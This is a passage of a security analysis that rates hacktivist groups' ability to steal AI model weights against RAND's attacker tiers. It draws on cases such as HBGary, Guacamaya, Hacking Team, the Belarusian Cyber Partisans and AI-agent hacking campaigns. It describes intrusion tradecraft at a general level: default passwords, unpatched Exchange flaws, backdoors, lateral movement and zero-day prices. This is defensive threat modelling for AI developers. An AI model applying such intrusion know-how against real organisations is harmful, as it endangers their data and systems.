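How much a compromised web server helps with a theft depends on what else it can reach. Many organisations rent their public website from a hosting company, on servers with no connection to their internal network. An attacker who found a way from the web server into the internal network would also have to avoid detection, but defacing the site alerts the victim to the break-in. Boutemeur and colleagues attribute defacements almost exclusively to hacktivists and regard them as a symbolic tactic for visibility and protest rather than a way to sustain an intrusion.

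### Industrial devices left on the internet

Water plants, farms and factories control pumps and valves through a screen called a human-machine interface. Staff often add remote-access software to operate the screen from elsewhere. If that software is open to the internet and has a weak or default password, a stranger can log in and use the same controls as the operator.

The December 2025 advisory from CISA and its partners describes pro-Russia groups that break into exposed devices with widely available scanning tools and password-guessing software. They record the screen while they change settings or lock the operators out, then publish the video. The agencies call the method unsophisticated, cheap and easy to copy. Groups also teach it to one another. Sector16, a novice group formed in January 2025, first claimed an intrusion jointly with Z-Pentest and later claimed others alone.

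These groups attack whichever devices they find exposed. They often learn whose device they entered only after leaving it, and they frequently name the wrong organisation. A thief of model weights would have to start with a specific developer and find a way in even if that developer had left nothing exposed.

These attacks usually leave operators temporarily unable to monitor the process, so they have to run it by hand. Some have caused more damage. The US Department of Justice alleges that CARR damaged controls at public water systems in several states and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. It also blames the group for a November 2024 attack on a Los Angeles meat plant that spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and set off an ammonia leak. CyberAv3ngers, a name associated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has also attacked water utilities.

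The closest equivalents at an AI developer are probably the controllers that run a data centre's cooling and power. Cyble reports growing attacks on building-management systems in general. An intruder who reached such a controller might be able to interrupt a training run, but the controller would not contain the weights. The same kind of scanning could also find a forgotten test server with its default password, which would be more useful to a thief. Of the three common methods, scanning for exposed devices is the most similar to the first stage of a theft, but it works only where the target has made a basic mistake.

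### How often hacktivists use each tool

Traffic floods account for most recorded hacktivist activity. Boutemeur and colleagues collected 4,875 incidents in the EU between July 2024 and June 2025, from attackers of every kind. Floods made up 76.7% of them and intrusions 17.8%. Hacktivists were behind almost 80% of the incidents and the great majority of the floods, but only a small share of the intrusions. Floods therefore made up roughly nine in ten hacktivist incidents, or more.

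The data came mainly from open sources, including groups' own announcements of traffic floods, with some from member states and private partners. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that more reports of a threat may reflect the audience's interest in it rather than more frequent attacks.

The National Cyber Security Centre of Lithuania recorded 5,418 incidents in 2025, with a regional focus on Lithuania, Poland, the Czech Republic, Ukraine and the United States. Its figures also cover all attackers:

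| Type of incident | Share of incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Traffic floods | 44.4% |
| Ransomware | 40.1% |
| Other compromises | 14.9% |
| Leaks | 0.4% |
| Defacements | 0.3% |

Floods make up a smaller share here partly because the centre recorded so much ransomware. Hacktivists carried out most of the floods. The 14.9% for compromises includes those by criminals and states, so it doesn't measure hacktivist break-ins. Only about 16 incidents were defacements, which suggests that either groups have largely given up the tactic or few people still report it.

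The Lithuanian centre could check claims of traffic floods against the list of targets that DDoSia sends its volunteers. Most of the confirmed floods that groups publicised were against websites on that list. Analysts have no such list for claimed break-ins to industrial systems.

Cyble recorded 1.06 million hacktivist "sightings" worldwide in 2025, up 51% from 700,000 in 2024. The 2025 count is more than 200 times the number of incidents in the EU dataset. The wider geography can't plausibly explain all of that difference, so a sighting is probably something much smaller than an attack, such as a post or a mention. Cyble concludes that hacktivists became significantly more dangerous in 2025, and it ends the same article by promoting its monitoring service. Its count is reasonable evidence that activity grew, but it doesn't show that the groups became more skilled.

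Figures for 2026 are more limited. In November 2026, the news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* reported ENISA's finding that ideology was still the leading cause of incidents in the EU. We can't tell from motive alone which methods the attackers used, though the EU's earlier ideological incidents were overwhelmingly traffic floods.

### Borrowed ransomware and wipers

The most destructive software in common hacktivist use is ransomware and wipers, which erase a victim's files for good. A group doesn't have to write either. Boutemeur and colleagues found that ransomware services and leaked "builders", programs that generate ready-to-use copies of a given ransomware, have lowered the barrier to entry. Brokers also sell access to networks they have already broken into, so a group with money can buy both the malware and access to a target.

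Cyble reports that hacktivists adopted ransomware more widely in 2025. It also notes some custom tools, including BQT Locker. The makers of BQT Locker may sympathise with Hezbollah, but nobody has verified an organisational link. Two pro-Ukrainian groups, BO Team and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, wiped or encrypted systems at Russian businesses and state bodies.

These attacks take more skill than a traffic flood, because the software is useless until the attacker has broken in. Damaging a whole company usually requires administrator rights on many machines, which a thief would also want. Getting those rights is the part that takes skill, and a leaked builder doesn't help with it. Having a wiper is therefore very little evidence that a group can break in, but using one successfully can be good evidence. Erasing a developer's weights would still not give the group a copy of them.

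AI had not obviously changed hacktivists' methods by the end of 2025. The use Cyble highlights is generating text and images for propaganda. But more useful tools were already free. The Lithuanian centre describes one, KawaiiGPT, a model released without safeguards that writes phishing emails and basic scripts for copying data out of a network. Such scripts save a beginner some time but don't help get past the protections around the data.

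### Why a large flooding network counts for little

The networks used for traffic floods can look like the work of a much higher tier. NoName057(16) had custom software and more than 100 servers around the world, which on its own might pass for the "major infrastructure" of an OC3 operation. Some researchers doubted that Anonymous Sudan was a grassroots group partly because it could afford to rent so many servers, and one theory was that Russia was behind it. The indictment named two brothers in Sudan, although Cloudflare says this doesn't rule out Russian involvement.

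Extra flooding capacity doesn't meet RAND's test for an attack vector because it doesn't bring an attacker closer to the weights. An attacker with a network ten times as large can knock a bigger website offline, but can't use it to find an unknown software flaw, gain wider permissions or decrypt a file. Rented servers have minor uses in a theft, such as guessing passwords or hiding where a connection comes from. An OC2 attacker could rent enough for either purpose within a $10,000 budget.

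A traffic flood could also serve as a distraction. CISA and its partners found that pro-Russia groups sometimes flooded a network to make it easier to break into its control systems. Against a developer's weight storage, this tactic might backfire because it would alert the security team. It would also slow the theft if it filled the connection the thief was using to copy out terabytes of data.

Most hacktivist groups' tools belong in OC1 when judged by their use in stealing model weights. Volunteers who run DDoSia, customers of a flooding service and people who log in to unprotected devices all use methods an amateur could learn in days. Groups that exploit a known flaw in a chosen website or deploy borrowed ransomware inside a network fit OC2, since one capable person could do either in a few weeks. The builders of the largest flooding networks invested more than an OC2 operation allows,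 but not in anything that would raise their tier for stealing weights. Placing a group in OC3 would require evidence of different tools, such as custom backdoors or zero-days.

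## Breaking in: stolen passwords, known flaws and zero-days

Few hacktivists try to break into a defended organisation's network, which is the first stage of stealing model weights. The handful of successful break-ins are better evidence of what hacktivists can do at their best than thousands of traffic floods.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines the five tiers, scores seven ways an outsider could get in, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%).

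| Way in | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed passwords and other credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Known flaw, fix available but not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Known flaw, no complete fix yet | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 |

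An OC2 operation does best by deceiving staff or attacking outdated software, either of which gives it a 60–80% chance of success.

### Passwords and deception

Attackers can get passwords without much skill. Many have leaked online in earlier breaches, brokers sell working logins, and a simple program can try common passwords until one works. Cracking takes slightly more effort. A website normally stores a scrambled version of each password, and an attacker who copies the list can scramble millions of guesses and look for matches.

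Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible even for OC1. The researchers attribute this mainly to mistakes by the defender's staff, since neither method needs much technical sophistication. The pro-Russia groups that log in to water plants' control screens with default passwords fit this explanation well.

HBGary Federal, a small US security contractor, was a harder target. In February 2011 its chief executive, Aaron Barr, said he had identified leading members of Anonymous, and a few of its hackers responded by breaking in. They copied scrambled passwords through a flaw in the company's custom-built website, then cracked Barr's, which was short. Barr also used that password for his email account, which had administrator rights over the company's mail. That let the hackers take over the mailbox of Greg Hoglund, who ran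 the sister company HBGary. Writing as Hoglund, they persuaded the administrator of another of his websites to reset a password and let them in. They then published tens of thousands of emails.

The evidence for this case is unusually good. The published emails include the exchange with the deceived administrator, so we don't have to rely on the hackers' account. Hector Monsegur, one of the intruders, later pleaded guilty in a US court to charges that covered the attack.

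A few people did all this in days, with almost no money. The website flaw was specific to HBGary Federal's own code, but it was a common type that hobbyists know how to look for. The operation fits OC2. It would be harder to repeat against a developer that makes staff confirm each login with a physical security key, because a cracked password would not be enough to log in.

Good public cases of hacktivists buying passwords are harder to find. A purchase leaves few traces, so we can't judge how often they do it from how few cases are public.

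### Known flaws and the Guacamaya thefts

When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, and working attack code often follows. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then exposed to people who could never have found the flaw themselves. Defenders may also have less time to react than they used to. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, describes a shrinking gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use. The evidence it gives for this concerns Chinese espionage groups, which have more resources than any hacktivist collective.

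The largest hacktivist theft of this kind was probably by Guacamaya, a group opposed to mining companies and Latin America's armed forces. In September 2022 it announced that it had taken about 10 terabytes of emails and documents from military and police bodies in Chile, Mexico, Peru, Colombia and El Salvador. About 6 terabytes came from Mexico's defence ministry.

In at least some of these thefts, Guacamaya used ProxyShell, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft had fixed the flaws by May 2021, and a researcher publicly explained how they worked that August. The victims therefore hadn't installed updates that had been available for about a year or more.

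There is no serious doubt that the thefts happened. Mexico's president at the time, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, confirmed the Mexican breach, the head of Chile's joint chiefs of staff resigned over the Chilean one, and journalists in several countries have reported from the files. The account of how Guacamaya got in comes largely from the group itself, and the public record is thinner for Mexico than for Chile. But ProxyShell is plausible, because criminals used the same flaws against many outdated mail servers in 2021.

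Six terabytes is within the range that RAND assumed for the size of a frontier model, so a hacktivist group has taken a model-sized amount of data from a large organisation before anyone stopped it. Copying that much over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second would take about five and a half days. A mail server has to exchange data with the internet all day, which makes a theft somewhat harder to notice, but a developer can keep its weights on machines that don't need to send out that much data.

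Guacamaya's success doesn't show that it belongs in OC3, because by RAND's scores an OC2 operation would probably have got into a mail server in that state too. Nor does the case show how well the group would do against flaws that lack a complete fix, where RAND gives an OC2 operation only a 20–40% chance of success.

### One zero-day, found by one person

The best-known claim that a hacktivist found a zero-day comes from Phineas Fisher, the pseudonym of whoever broke into Hacking Team in 2015. Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015, the intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, contracts and source code.

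Phineas Fisher posted an account of the attack in April 2016. Hacking Team had exposed very little to the internet, so Phineas Fisher looked for a flaw in one of its network devices. This took two weeks of reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it works. Phineas Fisher then wrote a modified version of the device's software with a hidden way in, and tested it on other organisations' devices before using it on Hacking Team. The account suggests that the whole attack took one person about 100 hours.

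Hacking Team confirmed the breach, and Adobe issued urgent fixes for Flash flaws that researchers found in the published files, so there is strong independent evidence that the theft was real. There is less evidence that the intruder used a zero-day. Phineas Fisher withheld the details, saying that the flaw was still unfixed, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unknown at the time or had been publicly reported but not fixed in that device. An Italian criminal investigation ended without identifying the intruder.

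The claim is technically plausible. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, including 21 in security and networking products. Web-facing business appliances often had simple flaws that let an outsider's input run as a command, which the researchers call "rudimentary avenues for initial access". Most edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet, also lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. A skilled person working alone could reasonably hope to find a flaw in such a product. Phones are much harder to break into, and several phone attacks uncovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws.

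If the account is true, the time and money involved fit OC2, which RAND gives a 20–40% chance of finding and using a zero-day. The skill was above the OC2 definition, because someone "broadly capable" in security usually couldn't write replacement software for an unfamiliar device. I would put this operation near the boundary between OC2 and OC3 and treat it as evidence about one exceptional person, since a collective can't acquire that skill just by recruiting more volunteers.

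### Buying a zero-day

A group that can't find a zero-day might try to buy one. RAND's $500,000 figure for an attack on the Chrome browser was only an illustration, but there is some evidence of real prices.

Leaked emails from Hacking Team show that in 2013 the company agreed to pay an independent researcher $45,000 for a Flash zero-day. In July 2025 a seller on a criminal forum asked $80,000 for a zero-day in WinRAR, a program that opens compressed files. Brokers, who buy from researchers and sell mainly to governments, offer the highest prices. One broker, Crowdfense, announced in 2024 that it would pay up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for one on the iPhone.

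| Zero-day | Price | Compared with the $10,000 OC2 budget | Compared with the $1 million OC3 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, sale in 2013 | $45,000 | 4.5 times | 4.5% |
| WinRAR, asking price in 2025 | $80,000 | 8 times | 8% |
| Chrome, broker's maximum offer in 2024 | $3 million | 300 times | 3 times |
| iPhone, broker's offer in 2024 | $5–7 million | 500–700 times | 5–7 times |

An OC2 operation could not afford any of these. An OC3 operation could buy one of the cheaper ones for less than a tenth of its budget, but could not afford the most expensive. The table mixes different kinds of price, though, and only the Flash figure comes from a known sale. A forum seller may accept less than the asking price or may have nothing to sell. The brokers' figures are what they offer researchers, so their customers presumably pay more.

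The purchase also has to suit the target. A WinRAR exploit works only if someone at the developer opens a malicious file, so the buyer would still have to trick an employee. An exploit for the developer's remote-access equipment would be more convenient, but the buyer would have to find one for sale.

States pay less per attack. RAND points out that attackers with established infrastructure develop and maintain such capabilities for repeated use, so each additional attack costs them much less than the first. A hacktivist group that bought a single zero-day would pay the full price for one operation, and might lose the use of the flaw as soon as the victim discovered it.

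I know of no well-documented case of an independent hacktivist group buying a zero-day. GlorySec advertised $200,000 for insider access, enough to cover the WinRAR asking price twice, but nobody has shown that the group had the money.

### A steady supply

Holding many zero-days is a different capability from finding or buying one. An attacker with a stock can choose a flaw that fits the target, use another to move further in, and replace any that the defenders discover. RAND scores holding a stock at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. Its experts disagreed more about this vector than about most other digital attacks, so the exact scores are less reliable. Even so, the large gap is between OC3 and OC4, so a steady supply mainly indicates a state operation.

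The public record for 2025 is consistent with this. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, Google attributed 42 of the year's 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. Commercial spyware vendors accounted for 15 and likely three more, and state espionage groups for 12 and likely three more. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine to confirmed or likely criminal groups. These figures add up to 42, so none of the attributed zero-days were linked to hacktivists.

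This doesn't prove that hacktivists used no zero-days, because 48 of the 90 had no attribution and the count includes only detected attacks. But it shows how rare the capability is, even among much richer groups. Google didn't see UNC2165, a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp, use a zero-day to break in until July 2025. FIN11 is among the most persistent criminal users of zero-days, and it or hackers associated with it used them to break in during four of the five years from 2021 to 2025.

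The hacktivist Phineas Fisher briefly held several zero-days after stealing files from Hacking Team that included the company's unpublished attacks on Flash. Publishing the files gave criminals working attack code within days and prompted Adobe to fix the flaws. A group that publishes what it steals will quickly use up any zero-days it acquires this way.

### What AI tools had changed by late 2026

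RAND marked only two of the seven break-in methods listed above, social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that attacks on software flaws are changing just as fast.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day attack that Google believes was developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the campaign before it began. The code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity rating, both typical of a language model's output. Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and build the attack.

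The zero-day let an attacker skip the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, but only with a valid username and password. The tool's developer had written in an exception based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Conventional testing programs look for crashes and tend to miss errors like this, but a language model can detect that the exception contradicts what the rest of the code is meant to do.

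These were experienced criminals, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. Evidence on cheap, automated break-ins is more relevant to low-skilled attackers. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies using agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that the hacker began the campaign on September 25 and tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker stole any data.

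Each attack cost about $50 in AI usage, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026). For 100 successful attacks, that comes to $5,000, which matches Reuters' "few thousand dollars". For all 1,200 attempts, it would be $60,000, so the $50 probably refers to successful attacks only.

The underlying research appears to be Snorre (2026), *Inside Cairn*, which the security company NorForge published the same day as the Reuters story. The language, the countries and the type of target all match. Cairn is a general problem-solving program that some people use for hacking. An operator enters a target and a goal, such as gaining lasting access to a shop's website. AI agents then investigate, record each discovery on a shared board, and use the board to decide what to try next. The operator can add hints but doesn't have to direct each step.

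Snorre found more than 20 Cairn control panels, likely in malicious use, that their operators had left open to anyone on the internet. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, probably belonged to one Chinese-language operation. Snorre treats this as a cluster of activity and sometimes calls it a group, so Reuters' "one hacker" may be too definite. Leaving the panels open was a basic mistake, so an operator may not need to be very careful to get results, but we can't judge from it how skilled the operator was at breaking in.

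About one attempt in twelve succeeded, which is a poor rate against any particular target and well below the chance that RAND gives even an OC1 operation against outdated software. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because RAND's attacker spends days on one company, while Cairn's operator spread a few weeks across more than a thousand. The campaign does show that each attempt now takes very little effort. An operator with a long list of shops can fail at most of them and still break into some. Someone who wants frontier weights has only a few developers to choose from, and those developers should have better security than an average online shop.

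Other reports from the same autumn suggest this was not an isolated case. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports findings by the security company Gambit Security, whose investigation of attacks on online marketplaces also led Snorre to look for open panels. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another financially motivated attacker, who used a team of agents to collect other organisations' login details. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used autonomous systems of several agents instead of typing requests into a chatbot.

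Several of RAND's scores for OC1 and OC2 now look too low. This is clearest for exposed credentials and known flaws, because agents can search for both around the clock at little cost. Their scores of 1 and 2 for finding individual zero-days may also be too low, at least for logic errors in open-source web software. There is less reason to revise the score for zero-days at scale, because Google's case involved one flaw in one product, and an attacker who wants a reliable stock still has to find, test and replace many.

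None of these AI cases involves hacktivists. Snorre judged that the operators of all the malicious panels appeared to be financially motivated, and the other attackers were criminals too. This is only weak evidence that hacktivists aren't using such tools, because the researchers were following criminal campaigns and operators who had left their panels unsecured. Hacktivists could easily adopt the same methods. Using Cairn requires no criminal connections, and at $50 per successful attack, even an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for 20.

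### The tier that the evidence supports

The best independent hacktivists reach OC2 for breaking in. HBGary Federal and the victims of Guacamaya lost their data through reused passwords, a deceptive email and outdated software. One capable person could carry out such attacks in a few weeks. The attacks worked against organisations including national militaries, so OC1 would be too low for the groups behind them. OC1 fits the many groups that have never broken into anything better protected than a device with a default password.

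For zero-days, the evidence supports rating hacktivists at OC2 in general, and possibly at OC3 for an exceptional individual. The OC3 rating rests on Phineas Fisher's account, which nobody has independently confirmed. No public evidence shows an independent group buying a zero-day or maintaining a supply of them. AI tools are a good reason for developers to assume somewhat more capability than this record shows. I would plan for a hacktivist who can find a new flaw in ordinary web software, although no such attack is publicly known yet.

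## Staying inside a network: backdoors, lateral movement and time undetected

An attacker may need weeks or months of undetected access to find and copy the model weights. Few hacktivists have kept access to a network that long. The best-documented exception is the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who want to overthrow the government of Alexander Lukashenko. Their longest operations took more people and time than OC2 allows, but their victims had serious security weaknesses.

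### What it takes to stay

A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. An intruder who wants to stay therefore installs a backdoor, a hidden program that starts whenever the machine does and accepts the intruder's commands. Its messages have to look like ordinary traffic, such as posts to a popular chat service. Careful intruders install several backdoors of different kinds, so they still have access if defenders find one.

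They also need higher privileges. Most large organisations run a central directory that controls who can log in to which computer. An ordinary employee can log in to a few machines but a directory administrator can log in to nearly all of them, so much lateral movement is a search for an administrator's password.

Staying inside a network takes steady work. In The Record's interview *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, from about early 2024, the group's spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, calls this work "holding the front line" and says the group could lose some of its access if it took a week off.

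RAND has no score for staying hidden, and Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out some skills, including combining attack vectors creatively. The closest vector to this is expanding illegitimate access, but a group can be good at that and still get caught, so the group's record is better evidence of whether it can stay hidden.

### Who the Cyber Partisans are

The group formed in September 2020, after Lukashenko claimed victory in an election that the US and other countries called fraudulent. Good Authority, a political science site, says many of the group's claims can't be verified but thinks it is small and closely linked, with strong ties to Belarus. Its members are former IT professionals. None had been hackers before, Shemetovets said in TRT World's *How I became the spokesperson for a secretive Belarusian ‘hacktivist’ group*.

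Only a few of the group's members break into networks. Shemetovets told TRT World that three to five out of about 30 did. A member later told Gallagher (2022), in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries*, that the group had about 60 people. About ten took part in hacking, and most of the rest built tools and analysed data. By early 2024, Shemetovets counted 30 core members and nearly 70 volunteers. All these numbers come from the group, which has reasons to exaggerate its size.

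Donations have allowed some core members to leave their jobs and hack full time. Skilled people are harder to get than money. Shemetovets told New Eastern Europe (2025) that many volunteers leave because the work is monotonous and risky, and that vetting a new member can take six months.

### The railway attacks

In January 2022 the Cyber Partisans encrypted files at Belarusian Railway, which Russia was using to move troops before it invaded Ukraine. The group demanded the release of 50 political prisoners and the exclusion of Russian troops from Belarus (Culverwell, 2022, *Without a free Ukraine, there is no chance*), but the government met neither demand.

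According to NDTV, the group claimed to have encrypted "some" servers, databases and workstations, but according to Fortune (2022), it claimed to have encrypted most of them. The railway admitted only that online ticket sales had stopped for "technical reasons".

The group attacked the railway again around the start of the invasion. Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee who helps run a forum for dissident railway workers, told Fortune that the hackers had damaged a traffic control system, which the railway later restored. He told Gallagher that hacking and physical sabotage together disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March. Gallagher could not verify this, though the railway announced 50 extra ticket offices while it repaired its systems.

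Encrypting computers across a national railway requires wide access, so the attack is fair evidence of lateral movement. It provides little evidence about persistence, because there is no independent account of how long the hackers had been inside. The network was also easy to move through. According to VICE's *Belarusian Cyber Partisans Explain Why They’re Hacking to Stop Russia*, Shemetovets said that some railway computers ran Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014.

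### Aeroflot and the claimed year of access

On July 28, 2025, the computer systems of Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, stopped working. The airline cancelled 108 flights that day, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot’s aftermath* (2025). The Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian group, said they had caused the outage. Aeroflot publicly admitted only a malfunction, but Russia's Prosecutor General's Office confirmed a hacker attack and opened a criminal case, as The Insider reported.

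The fullest account of the intrusion comes from The Bell, an independent Russian outlet that interviewed anonymous sources close to the airline and the investigation. The Record's *Russia’s flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report* and Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia’s flagship airline* (2025) summarise it. The hackers first got into Bakka Soft, a small company that developed apps for Aeroflot and had remote access to its network. Defenders noticed and removed them in January 2025, but nobody tightened security enough, and the hackers came back through the same company in May. They then obtained high-privilege accounts in Aeroflot's central directory and installed about two dozen malicious tools.

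The Record could not verify The Bell's account, but the account is more useful than the hackers' own because some of it comes from a technical report by the incident-response teams of several Aeroflot contractors.

| Hackers' claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| About a year inside the network | The Bell's sources date the first detection to January 2025 and the return to May |
| About 7,000 servers destroyed | The Bell describes a command to wipe roughly 10,000 workstations, but there is no outside count of destroyed servers |
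| 22 terabytes of data copied | The hackers published screenshots, recordings and a few gigabytes of files |
| Sabre reservation system compromised | Sabre said that Aeroflot does not use it |
| Chief executive's flight history copied | The hackers posted a screenshot that appears to show it |

Sabre's correction appeared in UNITED24 Media's *Russian Airline Hit by IT Outage, Pro-Ukraine Hackers Take Credit* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO’s Flight History After Cyberattack* (2025) reports that the hackers used the screenshot to answer Russia's media regulator, which had said it had "no confirmation" of a leak.

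The claim of a year's access is at best loosely true. The hackers may have first got in around July 2024 and gone unnoticed until January, but if The Bell is right, they then lost access for about four months. Their last unbroken stay ran from sometime in May to July 28, or 8 to 13 weeks. That is still long enough to search a large network, but much shorter than the SolarWinds intruders' 14 months.

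The 22 terabytes would equal several copies of a frontier model, but that figure is the hackers' own claim. By December 2025 they had published little more than three gigabytes besides the screenshots and recordings, or less than 0.02% of what they said they had taken. They may be holding back the rest.

### The group's own backdoor

Kaspersky's *TTPs of Cyber Partisans activity aimed at espionage and disruption* (2025) is the most detailed public study of the Cyber Partisans' tools. Kaspersky, a Russian company, examined attacks on factories and government bodies in Russia and Belarus and found a previously undescribed backdoor, which it named Vasilek. Vasilek receives commands through a private Telegram group and sends back keystrokes, screenshots and details of the victim's network. It runs only on computers the attackers have chosen, so a researcher who tests a copy elsewhere sees nothing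 suspicious.

Besides Vasilek, the attackers installed several remote-control programs in case defenders found it. They also relayed traffic through compromised machines, probably to reach computers with no direct internet connection. Their wiper, Pryanik, runs at a set time and can run again a month later if the victim fails to remove it.

Kaspersky found that nearly all the group's lateral-movement programs were publicly available and that the group used them unmodified. The attackers also made mistakes. They once failed to delete traces that let the analysts decode one of their tools, and in another case they left their communications unencrypted.

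Pryanik fits "advanced" on OASIS's skill scale because it is a new tool that exploits a known flaw in a legitimate security product to shut down the victim's protection. Kaspersky reported no zero-days, so nothing in its study supports a rating of "expert".

The Record's *Belarusian hackers taunt Kaspersky over report detailing their attacks* reports that, according to the Cyber Partisans, many of their victims had relied on Kaspersky's products. This gives Kaspersky an interest in making the attackers look exceptional, since that would reflect better on its products. But its study emphasizes the attackers' free tools and careless errors, which doesn't flatter them. The group also confirmed part of the study, saying it was not surprised that Kaspersky knew some of its techniques and admitting that it used wipers.

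### Months or years in a health network

The longest reported stay was in a Russian healthcare network. Solar, a security company owned by the state-controlled telecoms group Rostelecom, found the intrusion in December 2025 and traced it back to early 2024. Antoniuk (2026), in *Belarusian hacktivists spent two years inside Russian healthcare network, researchers say*, reports that Solar found a newer version of Vasilek there. The intruders had read sensitive medical data but destroyed nothing. Solar thought they were keeping their access for spying and for attacks on connected organisations.

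The Cyber Partisans then gave a shorter estimate of their time in the network than the investigators did, which hacktivists rarely do. *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports their claim that they entered the Moscow health department's network in 2023, gained administrator access, stayed for months and then abandoned it. Both accounts could be partly right if the group left backdoors running after it lost interest. In that case the network was compromised for about two years, but for most of that time nobody was working to stay hidden. Solar may also have misdated the evidence, or the hackers may be concealing what they did later. Given this uncertainty, "months" is the safer estimate.

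The Cyber Partisans kept quiet about this intrusion until Solar published its findings, and they say most of their current operations are secret. A desire for publicity therefore limits them less than it limits most hacktivists, and they may be more capable than the public record shows.

Their most recent large attack was on Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, at the start of November 2026. They and Silent Crow said they had been inside for about six months, spent four of those months quietly collecting documents and widening their access, and then wiped servers. Silent Crow claimed access to about 25,000 computers and other devices. None of these claims could be verified (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*). Rosstat confirmed an attack but said it had detected suspicious activity in time to respond and had found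 no evidence that protected data had leaked.

### Head Mare and BO Team

Russian security companies describe other pro-Ukrainian groups with custom malware. Kaspersky reported in September 2024 that one of them, Head Mare, had attacked organisations in Russia and Belarus, in sectors including government, transport, energy and manufacturing. The group used its own programs, PhantomDL and PhantomCore, to get a foothold, and ransomware built from leaked code to encrypt files. Positive Technologies tracks what is generally thought to be the same group under the name PhantomCore. In a 2025 campaign, the company counted 181 infected machines and found that the attackers stayed in a network for 24 days on average and 78 days at most.

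BO Team (also known as Black Owl) has been active since early 2024. Kaspersky reported in 2025 that the group could spend months inside a network before destroying anything, whereas most hacktivists strike soon after they get in. It combined a little-known backdoor, BrockenDoor, with DarkGate and Remcos, which criminals can buy. Its targets included Russian state bodies and technology, telecoms and manufacturing companies.

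These reports suggest that the Cyber Partisans are not unique, but nearly all the forensic evidence comes from Russian companies, because most of the victims are in Russia or Belarus, where Western investigators have little access. Kaspersky and Solar were also among Aeroflot's largest security contractors, according to Meduza. The US sanctioned Positive Technologies in 2021 for supporting Russian intelligence, an accusation the company rejected.

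Beleii's 2025 Positive Technologies study, *From cyberespionage to ideologically motivated attacks*, finds that some hacktivists have come close to the level of advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over long periods). But the study includes political hacktivists if they carried out sophisticated attacks, caused significant damage, had links to pro-state groups or acted in a state's interests. A group could act in a state's interests without any skill, so its inclusion in the study is little evidence that it is skilled.

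Reported links to Ukrainian services also make these groups harder to classify. Ukraine's military intelligence publicised BO Team's January 2024 attack on a Russian satellite-data centre and called the hackers volunteers. The Cyber Partisans say they pass data to Ukrainian intelligence, but they deny that any government funds or controls them. Kaspersky found only an indirect connection: an account it linked to the malware's operators belonged to chat groups of the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking campaign. Kommersant's *«Киберпартизан» осудили и по-русски, и по-белорусски* (2026) reports that Russia's Supreme Court banned the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow in July 2026, alleging that they cooperated with Ukraine's armed forces. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted by Gallagher, thought in 2022 that the Cyber Partisans looked like a "grassroots endeavor".

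Receiving tools, passwords or staff from a government would make a group more capable, whereas giving one stolen files does not. Operations that relied on a government's help would no longer show what volunteers can do alone. There is no public proof that the Cyber Partisans received such help from a state, but they have received some from other hackers. A spokesman for the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance told Gallagher that the two groups traded information and access to Russian systems.

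### People, months and money

The Aeroflot attack is the best case to estimate from, because the victim's investigators dated the intrusion and prosecutors confirmed the attack. The rough figures below assume that three to ten Cyber Partisans did the hacking. They exclude Silent Crow, whose size is unknown, and the people who built the tools.

| | OC2 | Aeroflot attack (estimate) | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
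| People | 1 | 3 to 10 | 10 |
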